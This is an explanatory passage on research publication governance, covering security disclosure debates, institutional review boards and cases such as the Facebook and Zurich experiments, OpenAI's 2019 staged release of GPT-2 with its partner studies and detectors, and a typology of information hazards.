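Publishing a flaw is often the only way the maker of a popular program can warn its users. It has millions of them, cannot reach them without attackers also hearing the warning, and cannot force them to install anything. An army, by contrast, can inform its soldiers privately and order them to act, so publicly revealing where it has hidden its guns would help the enemy and gain the army almost nothing.

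Swire also explains why hiding a design protects software less than it protects a fort. A concealed trap may stop the first attackers, but the survivors will warn the next group. An attacker can buy a copy of a popular program and attack it thousands of times at home, learning from each failure and losing almost nothing. The same is true of firewalls, which filter network traffic, and of encryption methods. Secrets that differ for each user, such as passwords, are still worth keeping.

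The case for openness assumes that disclosure gives attackers little they didn't already have, leads to better defences, and spreads those defences to other people. Swire thinks supporters of openness accept these assumptions too easily. All three may be false for a published flaw if attackers had missed it, no skilled programmer takes an interest in it, and users ignore the patch.

Aitel (2004), who ran the security company Immunity, rejected Swire's conclusion that computer security does not necessarily differ from physical security. People notice when a chair is stolen but may not notice when their computer is hacked. This makes the model harder to apply, though it doesn't refute it. The model depends on whether attackers already know about a flaw, and a defender who cannot see attacks cannot tell whether they do.

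Swire discussed the same uncertainty in the comments on a post by Shostack (2004), a security specialist who thought that hackers can work with incomplete information. Swire replied that, if so, attackers as a group probably already know much of what a disclosure would reveal, which weakens the case for secrecy. Both men were reasoning about software, and in 2020 researchers disputed whether such arguments also apply to AI.

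Coordinated disclosure moves a flaw from one of Swire's cases to another. Before a patch exists, the details are useful mainly to attackers and to the few engineers who can fix the flaw, so only those engineers should have them. Once the patch is available, every user can respond to the disclosure by installing it.

### Operations security and secure design

Machine learning developers have borrowed two other practices from computer security. Operations security, which the American military developed during the Vietnam War, means identifying information that would help an opponent and controlling its release. Each piece may look harmless on its own, but an attacker can learn which exploits to try from a job advertisement that names a company's database software. A laboratory with unreleased weights can similarly control who may copy the files and what its staff say about where it stores them.

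Secure-by-design architecture means building a system so that a single mistake does little damage. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out one of its main rules, least privilege, which gives each part of a system only the access it needs. A phone designed this way opens incoming images in an isolated process that cannot read the owner's messages. An attacker who finds a flaw in the image software needs another flaw to get further.

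## Institutional review boards: approving research before it begins

An institutional review board (IRB) reviews research before it starts, whereas coordinated disclosure begins after someone has found a flaw. American universities and hospitals run most of these boards, and many other countries have research ethics committees that do similar work.

### From Tuskegee to the Belmont Report

In 1932 the US Public Health Service and the Tuskegee Institute in Alabama began a study of 600 Black men, 399 of whom had syphilis. CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline* records that the researchers did not obtain informed consent and told the men they were receiving treatment for "bad blood". By 1943 penicillin was the standard treatment for syphilis, but the researchers did not offer it to the men. The study ended in 1972, after an Associated Press story brought it to public attention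 and an advisory panel found it "ethically unjustified".

The Tuskegee study was never secret. Its researchers published updates in a medical journal, according to *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events*. Homedes and Ugalde (2025) recount in *¿Esperamos demasiado de los comités de ética en investigación existentes?* that NIH began requiring a panel's approval for clinical studies in its own facilities in 1953, and that the Public Health Service extended the requirement in 1966. In 1969 a panel of medical experts considered the Tuskegee study and recommended continuing it, so neither open publication nor the judgement of other doctors protected the men.

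The government issued comprehensive regulations on 30 May 1974, according to *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*. In July, Congress passed the *National Research Act* (1974), which created a national commission to identify the ethical principles behind such rules. The commission set out these principles in 1979 in *The Belmont Report*, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) still publishes.

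The Belmont Report sets out three principles, each of which leads to a practical requirement. Respect for persons means letting people choose whether to take part, so researchers must seek informed consent. Beneficence means avoiding harm and increasing benefits, so somebody must assess the risks and benefits before the work starts. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits, and therefore how researchers select subjects. In the nineteenth century, for instance, poor hospital ward patients served as subjects while private patients received most of the improved care.

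### What a board can do

The main American regulation is the Common Rule, so called because many federal agencies have adopted it. It appears in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) and covers research on human subjects that a participating federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates. As with biosafety, much of the pressure to comply comes from conditions on funding. Under the U.S. Code's *Institutional Review Boards; Ethics Guidance Program*, an institution that applies for certain health research funding must assure the government that it has a review board.

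A board needs at least five members. At least one must work mainly in science, at least one must work mainly outside it, and at least one must have no connection to the institution, even through close family. Members with a conflicting interest in a project cannot take part in its review, except to supply information. The board may invite outside experts, but they cannot vote.

To approve a study, the board must find that it meets several conditions:

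- The design exposes subjects to no unnecessary risk, and the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and knowledge.
- The selection of subjects is fair, with extra safeguards for people who are vulnerable to pressure, such as prisoners and children.
- The researchers will seek and document informed consent, unless the rule allows the board to waive a requirement.
- Where appropriate, the researchers will monitor the data for signs of danger and protect the subjects' privacy.

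The board may approve the plan, demand changes or refuse it. If it refuses, it must explain why in writing and let the researcher respond. The institution's leaders can block a study that the board has approved, but they cannot approve one that it has refused.

An institutional review board's authority continues after approval. Researchers must get permission before changing the study, unless they need to remove an immediate hazard to a subject. The board can observe the work or send someone else to do so. It can also suspend or end its approval if the researchers break its conditions or if subjects suffer unexpected serious harm. Stopping a drug trial this way prevents further doses, but it would not recall a machine learning model's weights if they were already public.

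### Exempt, expedited and full review

The amount of review depends on the study:

| Track | Which studies qualify | Who reviews them | Continuing review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Studies within one of eight categories, such as many surveys and food-tasting studies | No board, except for a limited check in some categories, mostly of privacy | Not normally required |
| Expedited | Research on a government list that carries no more than minimal risk, and minor changes to approved studies | The board's chair or one or more experienced members | Not required unless the board decides otherwise |
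| Full | Other research that the rule covers | A meeting with most members present, including a non-scientist; a majority of those present must approve | At least once a year, until only data analysis or routine clinical follow-up remains |

A survey may be exempt if nobody can readily identify the respondents, or if a leak of their answers could not reasonably harm them. A brief, harmless experiment on consenting adults, such as an online game, may also qualify. If the researchers deceive the subjects about its purpose, the exemption applies only if the subjects agreed beforehand that they might be misled.

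A new study qualifies for expedited review only if it both belongs to a listed category and carries no more than minimal risk. "Minimal" means that the likelihood and severity of harm are no greater than in daily life or a routine physical or psychological examination. Lincoln University's *Expedited Categories 45 CFR 46.110* reproduces part of the list, which includes research on perception, communication and social behaviour. Interviews about people's hobbies would probably qualify, but interviews about their undetected crimes, though in the same category, might carry more than minimal risk because a leak could send someone to prison.

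An expedited reviewer applies the same criteria as the full board and can require changes, but only the full board can refuse a study. The Common Rule requires HHS to evaluate the list of research eligible for expedited review at least every eight years, yet in February 2025 HHS's *45 CFR 46* page still directed readers to the 1998 version.

### When nobody is a research subject

A board has duties only when research involves a human subject, which the Common Rule defines narrowly. The person must be alive, and the researcher must either obtain information by intervening or interacting with them, or use private information that can readily be linked to them. Private information includes medical records and behaviour that people reasonably expect nobody to observe or record.

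Much computing research falls outside this definition. Someone who trains a language model on public web pages does not interact with the people who wrote them, and the pages are generally not private. Even if some of the material counts as identifiable private information, the rule exempts research that reuses it when it is publicly available. If a criminal later uses the model to defraud people, those victims are not subjects either, because the researcher never studied them.

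A federally funded team might need approval to test whether its model can change the minds of 50 volunteers, but not to release the same model to millions of people. A company that uses only its own money may not need approval for either, unless another law applies.

### Effects that boards must ignore

The Common Rule also limits which harms a board should consider when research involves human subjects. Under section 46.111(a)(2), a board should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as the effect of the research on public policy.

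Suppose psychologists want to find out which messages most effectively discourage people from voting. The board would consider whether the messages might distress the volunteers, whether the volunteers had agreed to take part and whether their answers would stay private. It should not refuse the study on the grounds that a political party might use the published findings to discourage its opponents' supporters from voting.

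There is a good case for this restriction. Five people at a university cannot reliably predict how the world will use a finding, and a board allowed to try could block research simply because its members disliked the political implications. Protecting subjects is also a task that a board can complete. But there may be nobody else responsible for asking about misuse before the work starts.

The restriction does not follow from the ethical principles behind the rule. The Belmont Report recognises that research can bring risks to "society at large", although it normally gives special weight to the risks to subjects. In a footnote to the report, the commission declined to make policy on social experimentation because the problems might differ substantially from those of biomedical research.

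The Common Rule did not apply to the H5N1 experiments because their subjects were ferrets. Even if the subjects had been human volunteers, a board could not have considered the possibility that someone would use the published mutations to make a weapon. American officials dealt with that danger through separate policies on dual use research. People who later set up review bodies for AI research likewise had to add the question about wider harm that the Common Rule leaves out.

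### The Menlo Report

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security published the Menlo Report, which adapts the Belmont principles to research on information and communication technology. A group of computer scientists, lawyers and ethics specialists wrote it in response to studies in which researchers affect people they never meet.

A researcher might take control of a botnet, a network of computers that criminals have hijacked, to learn how it works. If she collects nothing about the computers' owners, a board may conclude that she has no human subjects, even though a mistaken command could crash a computer in a hospital. The Menlo Report asks researchers to identify everyone their work might harm, including the owners of networks and the people who rely on them, and to plan how to limit the damage if something goes wrong.

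The Menlo Report keeps the three Belmont principles and adds a fourth, respect for law and public interest. Under this principle, researchers should follow the relevant laws, be open about their methods and accept responsibility for the results. A security researcher often has to deal with several laws at once, because a single experiment may involve computers in many countries.

The Menlo Report is guidance and did not change the legal definition of a human subject or the instruction to ignore long-range effects. Some security conferences now refer authors to it, which gives researchers a reason to read it, but conference reviewers do not see a paper until the experiment is over.

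### Two experiments on people online

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users without telling them. It showed some users fewer posts containing positive words and others fewer posts containing negative words. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. People who saw fewer positive posts then used fewer positive words themselves, a difference of about one word in a thousand.

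Adam Kramer worked for Facebook, while Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock had worked on the study at Cornell University. Cornell's board decided it did not need to review the project, because Facebook had run the experiment and Hancock had seen only the results. The paper, however, credits all three with designing the research. Because Facebook was a private company using its own money, it did not have to follow the Common Rule.

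The paper treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. This is hard to defend, since a user who clicks through a general policy learns nothing about a particular experiment, and the policy did not mention research until some months after the experiment. The journal published an expression of concern in July 2014.

A board might still have allowed the study. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer argued that it could have qualified for a waiver of consent because the risk was small and telling users in advance could have spoiled the result. The Belmont Report accepts incomplete disclosure in some cases but also calls for a plan to inform subjects afterwards when appropriate. Facebook did not tell the users whose feeds it had altered. Even if a board had approved the experiment, review would probably have improved it.

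The University of Zurich's experiment did go to an ethics committee. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. Some comments were written as if by invented people, including a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some comments, the researchers first used another model to guess the recipient's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

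The committee had told the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. Its advice was not binding, and the researchers went ahead without fully following it. According to the forum's moderators, the researchers also switched from the arguments described in their plan to personalised ones without consulting the committee again. The moderators told the forum's members about the experiment in April 2025. The university formally warned the lead researcher and promised stricter review, and the team decided not to publish.

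American rules would have been stricter on paper. The researchers could not have used the exemption for harmless experiments, because the forum's users had never agreed to be misled, and a board would have had to approve the switch to personalised arguments in advance. But a board can enforce that requirement only if it learns of the change. By the time the moderators learned of the experiment, the researchers had already posted the comments, and it was too late to suspend the work. A draft had also circulated claiming that the models changed people's minds three to six times as often as human commenters did, so withholding the final paper did not keep the main finding private.

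### Consistency and cost

Boards often disagree about the same study. Green, Lowery and colleagues sought approval for one observational study at 43 clinics of the US Department of Veterans Affairs and reported the results in *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (2006). One site exempted the study, 10 gave it expedited review, 31 required full review and one rejected it as too risky. Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286. The process took the team about 4,680 staff hours over 19 months.

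Boards can reasonably reach different decisions because clinics serve different patients, but local circumstances are unlikely to explain why this purely observational study needed no review at one clinic and was unacceptable at another. The delays also do not represent every board, because a project with 43 sites has far more opportunities for delay than one with a single site.

Since January 2020, the Common Rule has generally required American institutions that collaborate on a study to rely on a single board. This prevents contradictory decisions within a project, but different boards can still reach different decisions on similar projects.

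The boards are also expensive. Sugarman and colleagues (2005), in *The Cost of Institutional Review Boards in Academic Medical Centers*, estimated a median annual cost of about $740,000 per centre, with costs ranging from about $170,000 to $4.7 million. Comparing that spending with the harm it prevents is much harder. Abbott and Grady (2011), in *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs*, examined 43 studies and found plenty of evidence about how boards work and how much they differ, but little about how well they protect research participants.

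## GPT-2, February to November 2019: a model released in stages

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, a research company in San Francisco, announced a language model called GPT-2 but published only a small version of it. Because OpenAI was private and had trained the model on public web pages, no biosafety committee or institutional review board had authority over the release. OpenAI's staff had to decide what to release and when, and they said they were not sure they had decided correctly.

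According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), GPT-2 learned from 40 gigabytes of text on 8 million web pages. Given a few lines, it could continue in the same style for a page. In one sample it continued an invented report about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, adding a biologist named Jorge Pérez from the University of La Paz. Good results usually took a few tries. About half the samples were reasonable on subjects common in the training data, such as Brexit, but the model did badly on technical subjects. It also sometimes described fires burning under water.

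GPT-2 is a very weak model by current standards. The largest version has 1.5 billion weights, less than a quarter as many as OLMoE, which runs on a phone. By 2024 anyone with a rented server could train the smallest version from scratch in 90 minutes for about $20, as the programmer Simon Willison (2024) noted in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*. The events of 2019 show how a staged release works and how other laboratories respond to one, but they provide little evidence about the danger of stronger models.

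### Why OpenAI withheld the full model

OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. People already did these things by hand, but a model could do them cheaply and on a large scale.

OpenAI called its decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure", using an older name for coordinated disclosure, and also pointed to the debates about publication in biotechnology and cybersecurity. It borrowed the idea loosely, since no software patch can stop readers from believing a plausible false story. OpenAI hoped researchers would use the delay to study the risks and the public would learn to be more sceptical of text online.

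*Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's thesis, draws on interviews with many of the people involved and gives a fuller account of the motives. OpenAI's staff tried out the model throughout 2018 as it improved, and some colleagues advised against releasing it before the American elections that November. A senior employee whom Shevlane calls Cameron remembered sitting in an airport, generating fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and being startled by how good the model had become.

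Cameron also described a symbolic purpose. He expected models to improve quickly and wanted researchers to change their publishing habits before the stakes were high. OpenAI was also watching its competitors. In January 2019, Google researchers had listed writing long, realistic articles among the exciting uses of a related method, and OpenAI wanted to frame the subject before others did.

### Four sizes in nine months

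OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in four sizes, measured in parameters, or weights. Larger versions generally wrote more coherent text, so OpenAI released the smallest first. The table follows the timeline in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the release.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters of the version released | What OpenAI published with it |
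|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper, a blog post and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training data and a simple program for detecting GPT-2's text |
| August | 774 million | The first version of the report and a template contract for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and documentation, and a stronger detector with its code |

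In February OpenAI withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the three larger versions. It said only that it would discuss the strategy again in six months, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it would ever release the larger versions. OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" in May, when it explained that people would have time to study each version and its effects before the next one came out.

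Before releasing the 355-million-parameter model in May, OpenAI considered, among other things, how easily each model size produced coherent text, how much people wanted the model for good purposes and how soon others might publish something similar. It concluded that many groups could already train an equally capable model.

OpenAI released the weights under a standard open-source licence, to which it added a request to use GPT-2 responsibly and label its output. Shevlane doubts that the request created a legal duty and knows of no attempt to enforce it.

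### The critics' case

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, described the academic reaction as largely negative in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), published the day after the announcement. Many researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. The announcement did attract a lot of publicity. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an essay in The Gradient calling for full release, mentions a flurry of stories about AI research that had become "too dangerous to release".

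Shevlane thinks a laboratory can hardly avoid this accusation. If it says its model is dangerous in a new way, it also implies it has made an advance, and academics already felt that companies took too much credit for the whole field's work. One researcher joked on Twitter about GPT-2 beating the previous record on a standard test by 0.8 points: "So it's dangerous now." Cameron's account partly supports the critics, since OpenAI did want attention for the question of how to publish. Wanting that attention is different from inventing a danger to promote a product, although employees are not neutral witnesses to their own motives.

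Academics also objected to losing access. Anyone who wanted to find the largest model's weaknesses, or build a defence against it, had to become one of OpenAI's few partners. Shevlane concludes that OpenAI chose to limit the model's spread when this conflicted with giving researchers access.

Other critics thought the effort was futile. An assistant professor at New York University told reporters that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results within a month or two. Shevlane puts the cost of that computing power at $25,000 to $50,000, which many companies and some universities could afford. OpenAI had conceded from the start that others could copy GPT-2. It claimed only that withholding the weights reduced the number of groups who could publish a copy early and gave everyone more time to discuss the consequences.

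OpenAI also had defenders. Some critics had compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which also made fakes easier to produce without ruining society. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* answers that fake media had never been so easy to generate, and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

### Access under contract

OpenAI gave four institutions access to the larger versions before the public had them:

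- Cornell University studied how readily people believe disinformation written by a language model.
- A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use GPT-2.
- The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias.
- The University of Texas at Austin studied whether statistical methods can still recognise GPT-2's text after fine-tuning.

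Partners received the model under a legal agreement, used it through a secure interface, or both. The agreement allowed only the research uses that OpenAI had approved for each partner. Partners could not pass the model on or use it commercially. They had to report their progress every four weeks and deliver a written account at the end.

Partners had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, so that OpenAI could review it for safety. They could not publish without OpenAI's written approval, which it could refuse only on safety grounds. OpenAI was reviewing research about its own product, a conflict of interest that would disqualify a member of an institutional review board. The agreement also limited OpenAI's liability but not the partners'.

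Unlike the officials who handled the H5N1 papers, OpenAI managed to limit access to approved researchers, but only at four institutions and after long negotiations. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that no standard procedure would suit every case. They suggested vetting researchers once for access to several models, as some genetics projects do for access to their data. They also warned that every additional partner makes a leak more likely.

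### Whether readers believed GPT-2

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain ran Cornell's surveys. In their early work a person picked the best of the articles the model generated, as someone running a disinformation campaign might. In August OpenAI reported that 72 per cent of one group of readers found such articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from the *New York Times*. When it announced the release of the 774-million-parameter version, OpenAI said findings like this made it more cautious about releasing language models.

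Picking the best samples hides how often a model fails, so Kreps and McCain then tested GPT-2 without human selection. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three largest versions, all from the first sentence of a news article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray material such as advertisements. For each version, 200 people recruited online each read one story and rated its believability, accuracy and clarity from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings and rescaled the total to a range of 1 to 10.

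The average score was 6.07 for the 355 million version, 6.72 for the 774 million version and 6.91 for the largest. Only the first increase was statistically significant. Still, 19 readers gave the largest version perfect marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774 million version.

Many readers who noticed errors or missing sources still called a story credible because it seemed plausible. Others were less forgiving, and one objected that a story mentioned two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Several suspected fake news, but none said they thought a machine had written the story they read.

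OpenAI cited the small difference between the two largest versions as a reason to release the largest in November. This is weak support, because Kreps and McCain expected the difference to become statistically significant with more readers. They also surveyed readers for one size at a time, so differences between the groups may have affected the scores, and all the stories were about the same event.

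OpenAI compared the largest version with the 774 million version because that one was already public. But the largest version scored 0.84 points above the 355 million version, more than four times the difference OpenAI cited. A developer who compares each version only with the previous one can find each change small even if the changes add up to a large one.

### Whether software could detect it

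If software could reliably recognise GPT-2's text, websites could filter it out and a release would do less harm. OpenAI therefore tested detectors on an even mix of human writing and GPT-2 output, so that guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

Detection accuracy depended on how the program picked each word. GPT-2 gives each possible next word a probability, and the program can be set to draw from all the words in proportion to their probabilities, or only from the 40 most likely. Limiting the choice to 40 makes the text more predictable. The simple detector from May, which used the frequency of words and word pairs, identified the largest version's text with 93 per cent accuracy under that limit but 74 per cent without it.

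For the November release, OpenAI built a stronger detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language model designed to analyse text rather than generate it. This detector was about 95 per cent accurate on text from the largest GPT-2. A version trained only on text generated with the 40-word limit was about 99 per cent accurate on similar text, but no better than guessing on text generated without the limit.

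Nucleus sampling produced the best training examples. This method picks from the most likely words that together reach a chosen share of the total probability, so the number of candidates varies from word to word. A detector trained on text the largest GPT-2 generated this way was 94 to 97 per cent accurate under all three settings. Short texts were harder to classify, and accuracy reached about 90 per cent only at around 70 English words.

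Someone trying to avoid detection can also fine-tune the model. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one of its earlier detectors fell to 76 per cent. Training the RoBERTa detector on a mixture of settings made it better at detecting text from fine-tuned models.

Even 95 per cent accuracy is too low for a busy website. If GPT-2 wrote 10,000 of a million posts, a detector that was right 95 per cent of the time on both human and machine-written posts would catch 9,500 of the machine-written ones but wrongly flag 49,500 human ones. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate. It had not made this a condition of release, and in November it recommended combining detectors with human judgement and information about the account, such as how fast it posts.

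### Looking for misuse

The Middlebury centre tested what an extremist group might do with the model. Its researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 separately on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist texts. They prompted each version with "The greatest danger facing the world today is" and collected about 50 long answers from each.

The four versions quickly picked up the vocabulary of their sources, and a program that grouped the answers by topic could largely tell the ideologies apart. The white supremacist version sometimes argued the wrong side, apparently because one of its sources had described opposing views in order to attack them. The experiment shows that GPT-2 could imitate propaganda, but the researchers did not test whether anyone would find the output persuasive.

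The researchers also ran the text through Grover, a detector from another laboratory. It missed most of the fine-tuned output but almost never flagged human writing as machine-generated. They argued that even a few flagged posts from one group of accounts would therefore be good grounds for suspicion.

OpenAI looked for misuse by reading public forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, which it attributed to the press coverage. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and the people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. By November OpenAI had seen talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code or documentation suggesting that anyone was building a tool for either.

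This method works best on amateurs who discuss their plans in public. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that skilled criminals and governments are much harder to observe, and OpenAI said it could not devote significant resources to them. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

Good uses of GPT-2 were easier to find than harmful ones. Developers had used it to build tools for completing code, correcting grammar and writing poetry. OpenAI took the variety of these tools as a sign that larger versions would bring further benefits.

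### Copies of GPT-2

A staged release can delay misuse only if others who can build a similar model also hold theirs back. Several groups soon had to decide whether to do so.

In late May, researchers at the University of Washington and Ai2 announced Grover, a family of models like GPT-2 that they had trained on news articles. Users could guide the models' output by supplying a headline and a web address. People rated Grover's propaganda as more trustworthy than human-written propaganda. The team also trained detectors, and the largest Grover model recognised text generated by Grover models with 92 per cent accuracy.

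Rowan Zellers, who led the project, told Shevlane that the biggest danger was in not releasing such models, because defenders would then be unprepared when an adversary built one. His team did not release its largest text generator publicly but gave it to researchers who asked by email. Zellers checked these researchers mainly by searching for their names online. The team also published its training code and detectors of every size.

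OpenAI agreed that releasing a model can help defenders, but replied that it also makes misuse possible and that the defences can fail. OpenAI also disputed the claim that a generator is the best detector of its own text, since RoBERTa detected GPT-2's text better than a GPT-2 of equal size did. This weakens the case for publishing a generator's weights, since defenders can train a detector on published samples, such as those OpenAI released in May. Without the weights, however, they cannot produce new samples to prepare for an attacker's fine-tuning.

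Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, built his own copy of GPT-2 that spring. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, published in June, he estimated that he had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money, while Google provided most of the computing power free. He published his code and a model slightly larger than OpenAI's 355-million-parameter version, and announced that he would release the full-sized one on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to.

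OpenAI contacted Leahy almost immediately. Jack Clark, who led its policy team, told him more about the possible dangers and about the Russian disinformation campaign around the annexation of Crimea. Leahy found the conversation helpful but still leaned towards release. He changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. Shlegeris thought GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but he argued that researchers needed to get used to respecting one another's safety concerns before someone built a dangerous model.

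Leahy then announced that he would not release the full-sized copy. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a forum post named after his essay, points out that this copy was weaker than the smallest GPT-2, which was already public. One commenter therefore called the decision purely symbolic. But Leahy's reasons were about precedent, which did not depend on how good his copy was.

In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, released the weights of a 1.5 billion parameter copy of GPT-2. Its scores on the usual measures fell between those of OpenAI's two largest versions. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated that training it took about $50,000 of computing power, which Google again provided. They argued that if two master's students with no experience of language models could copy GPT-2, many others could too, and that defenders needed such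 models to detect machine-written text. Gokaslan later told Shevlane that a patient person could have done it for under $10,000.

The students had repeatedly sent GPT-2's developers technical questions and received no answer. They did not tell OpenAI's policy team that they planned to publish. OpenAI had withheld its training data, so the students collected their own from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, and they released this dataset too. In 2023 people were still downloading it close to 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

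The copying also shows how one partial release can undermine another. The Grover team had withheld the weights of its largest generator but published the training code, which the Brown students adapted to build their model. In September the Grover team released its largest generator too, on the grounds that other large language models were now public.

The same month, Salesforce released CTRL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters. Users could choose the style it wrote in, such as that of a Reddit forum about conspiracy theories. Critics of OpenAI had argued that GPT-2 was too hard to control to be much use to criminals, and CTRL was designed to be easier to control. Its developers asked users not to use it to promote violence or hatred, but acknowledged that the request had no legal force.

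Salesforce argued that publishing CTRL would let others verify the research and develop defences, and that voluntary moratoriums by scientists could not adequately control misuse. It consulted Partnership on AI but not OpenAI's policy team. Shevlane treats the release as a defection from OpenAI's plan. OpenAI described it more favourably, listing CTRL among projects that had tried new review processes based on Partnership on AI's work.

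Several companies followed OpenAI's lead. Hugging Face, which then made conversational software, said it would not release a larger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 thought people exaggerated the risk of fake news, but it still released only a version of its model that was as large as those already public. Nvidia, which sells the processors used for training, built a model with 8.3 billion parameters and published the code but not the weights. Cameron thought Nvidia wanted to avoid bad publicity.

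Commercial interests also worked against restraint. Google wanted researchers to use its processors instead of Nvidia's, and models like GPT-2 were good advertisements for them. According to Gokaslan, the team that donated the computing power asked the Brown students to publish quietly because Leahy's project had attracted too much attention.

### How much the delay achieved

OpenAI held back its largest model for nine months, but Shevlane estimates that people who wanted to misuse such a model could download a similar one after only four to seven months. He calls the staged release a partial success. By November, withholding the weights no longer kept the capability from anyone, and Cameron admitted that this contributed to the decision to publish. OpenAI said publicly that it had kept to its schedule to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

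Solaiman and colleagues accepted part of the critics' argument about copying. They wrote that once OpenAI had described GPT-2 and released the smaller versions, security through obscurity was no longer a valid strategy, because motivated people could reproduce the rest. They also regretted how little laboratories knew about one another's plans. The value of OpenAI's restraint depended on how soon others would publish, which OpenAI had been unable to predict.

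OpenAI found little evidence of misuse during the nine-month staged release. The delay may have discouraged misuse, or OpenAI may have missed what skilled groups were doing. GPT-2 may also have been too unreliable to be worth misusing, since it still needed a good deal of human supervision to produce convincing messages consistently. Nobody released an equally capable model without delay in February 2019, so there is no comparison case to distinguish between these explanations.

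Anyone could download the Brown students' model from late August and CTRL from September, yet by early November OpenAI still saw no sign that people were using such models for harm. This suggests that an earlier release of GPT-2 would not have led to much visible misuse by amateurs. But two months is a short time, and spammers may have needed longer to build their tools.

The November report includes studies by two of OpenAI's partners, Cornell and Middlebury, but none by Oregon or Texas, whose work was still in progress. OpenAI did its own study of bias by sorting at least 100 of GPT-2's answers to each of a series of prompts. It found, for example, that GPT-2 strongly associated the word "criminal" with men. The two largest versions did not differ significantly in their biases about gender, race or religion.

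Clark, by then at the AI company Anthropic, looked back on the decision in 2024. In passages that Willison (2024) quotes in *GPT-2 five years later*, he warned that people can correctly foresee what a technology will lead to and still be wrong about when. He considered this a serious problem for people who justify present policies by the future risks they imagine. He still supported OpenAI's 2019 request that governments monitor the spread and effects of AI more systematically.

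## July 2019: the three fields' practices turned into release choices

On 31 July 2019, Aviv Ovadya, founder of the Thoughtful Technology Project, and Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge published a short paper on how to release research that others could misuse. OpenAI was still withholding the two largest versions of GPT-2 at the time. Ovadya and Whittlestone wanted people to compare the many ways of releasing a model instead of arguing about whether to release it, and they took some of those ways from the three older fields. They took no position on when researchers should withhold their work.

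*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) asked whether some AI results needed a risk assessment before publication, as in biotechnology and computer security, or whether that would be premature. Ovadya and Whittlestone later tried to work out what a system for such assessments would consist of.

### Three kinds of hazard

They begin with what a malicious person can take from research, adapting a list by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. Instructions for mass-producing fake news stories are an information hazard in this sense, but the stories themselves are not, because they are false.

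Ovadya and Whittlestone distinguish three hazards by what the research supplies and whom it helps:

- A product hazard is software that people can use for harm as it stands. It helps people with little technical skill, and people with weak motives, such as those who deceive strangers for fun.
- A data hazard is detailed information or output, such as code, training data or a trained model. It helps people who have some technical skill but no good researchers of their own.
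- An attention hazard is research that draws notice to a dangerous idea or to dangerous data. It helps people who had not realised that a new technology could serve their aims.

One project can create all three kinds of hazard. The weights of a voice-cloning model are a data hazard, a website that runs the model is a product hazard, and a press release about using it to fool a bank is an attention hazard.

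Bostrom's list has no product hazard, but it includes idea hazard, which Ovadya and Whittlestone leave out. A general idea can be dangerous without any details. The idea of a fission bomb, for example, might have been all the guidance a well-prepared physicist needed. Bostrom uses "attention hazard" only for publicity about things already known. This distinction helps with release decisions because a researcher can keep a new idea private but can only avoid drawing attention to a known one.

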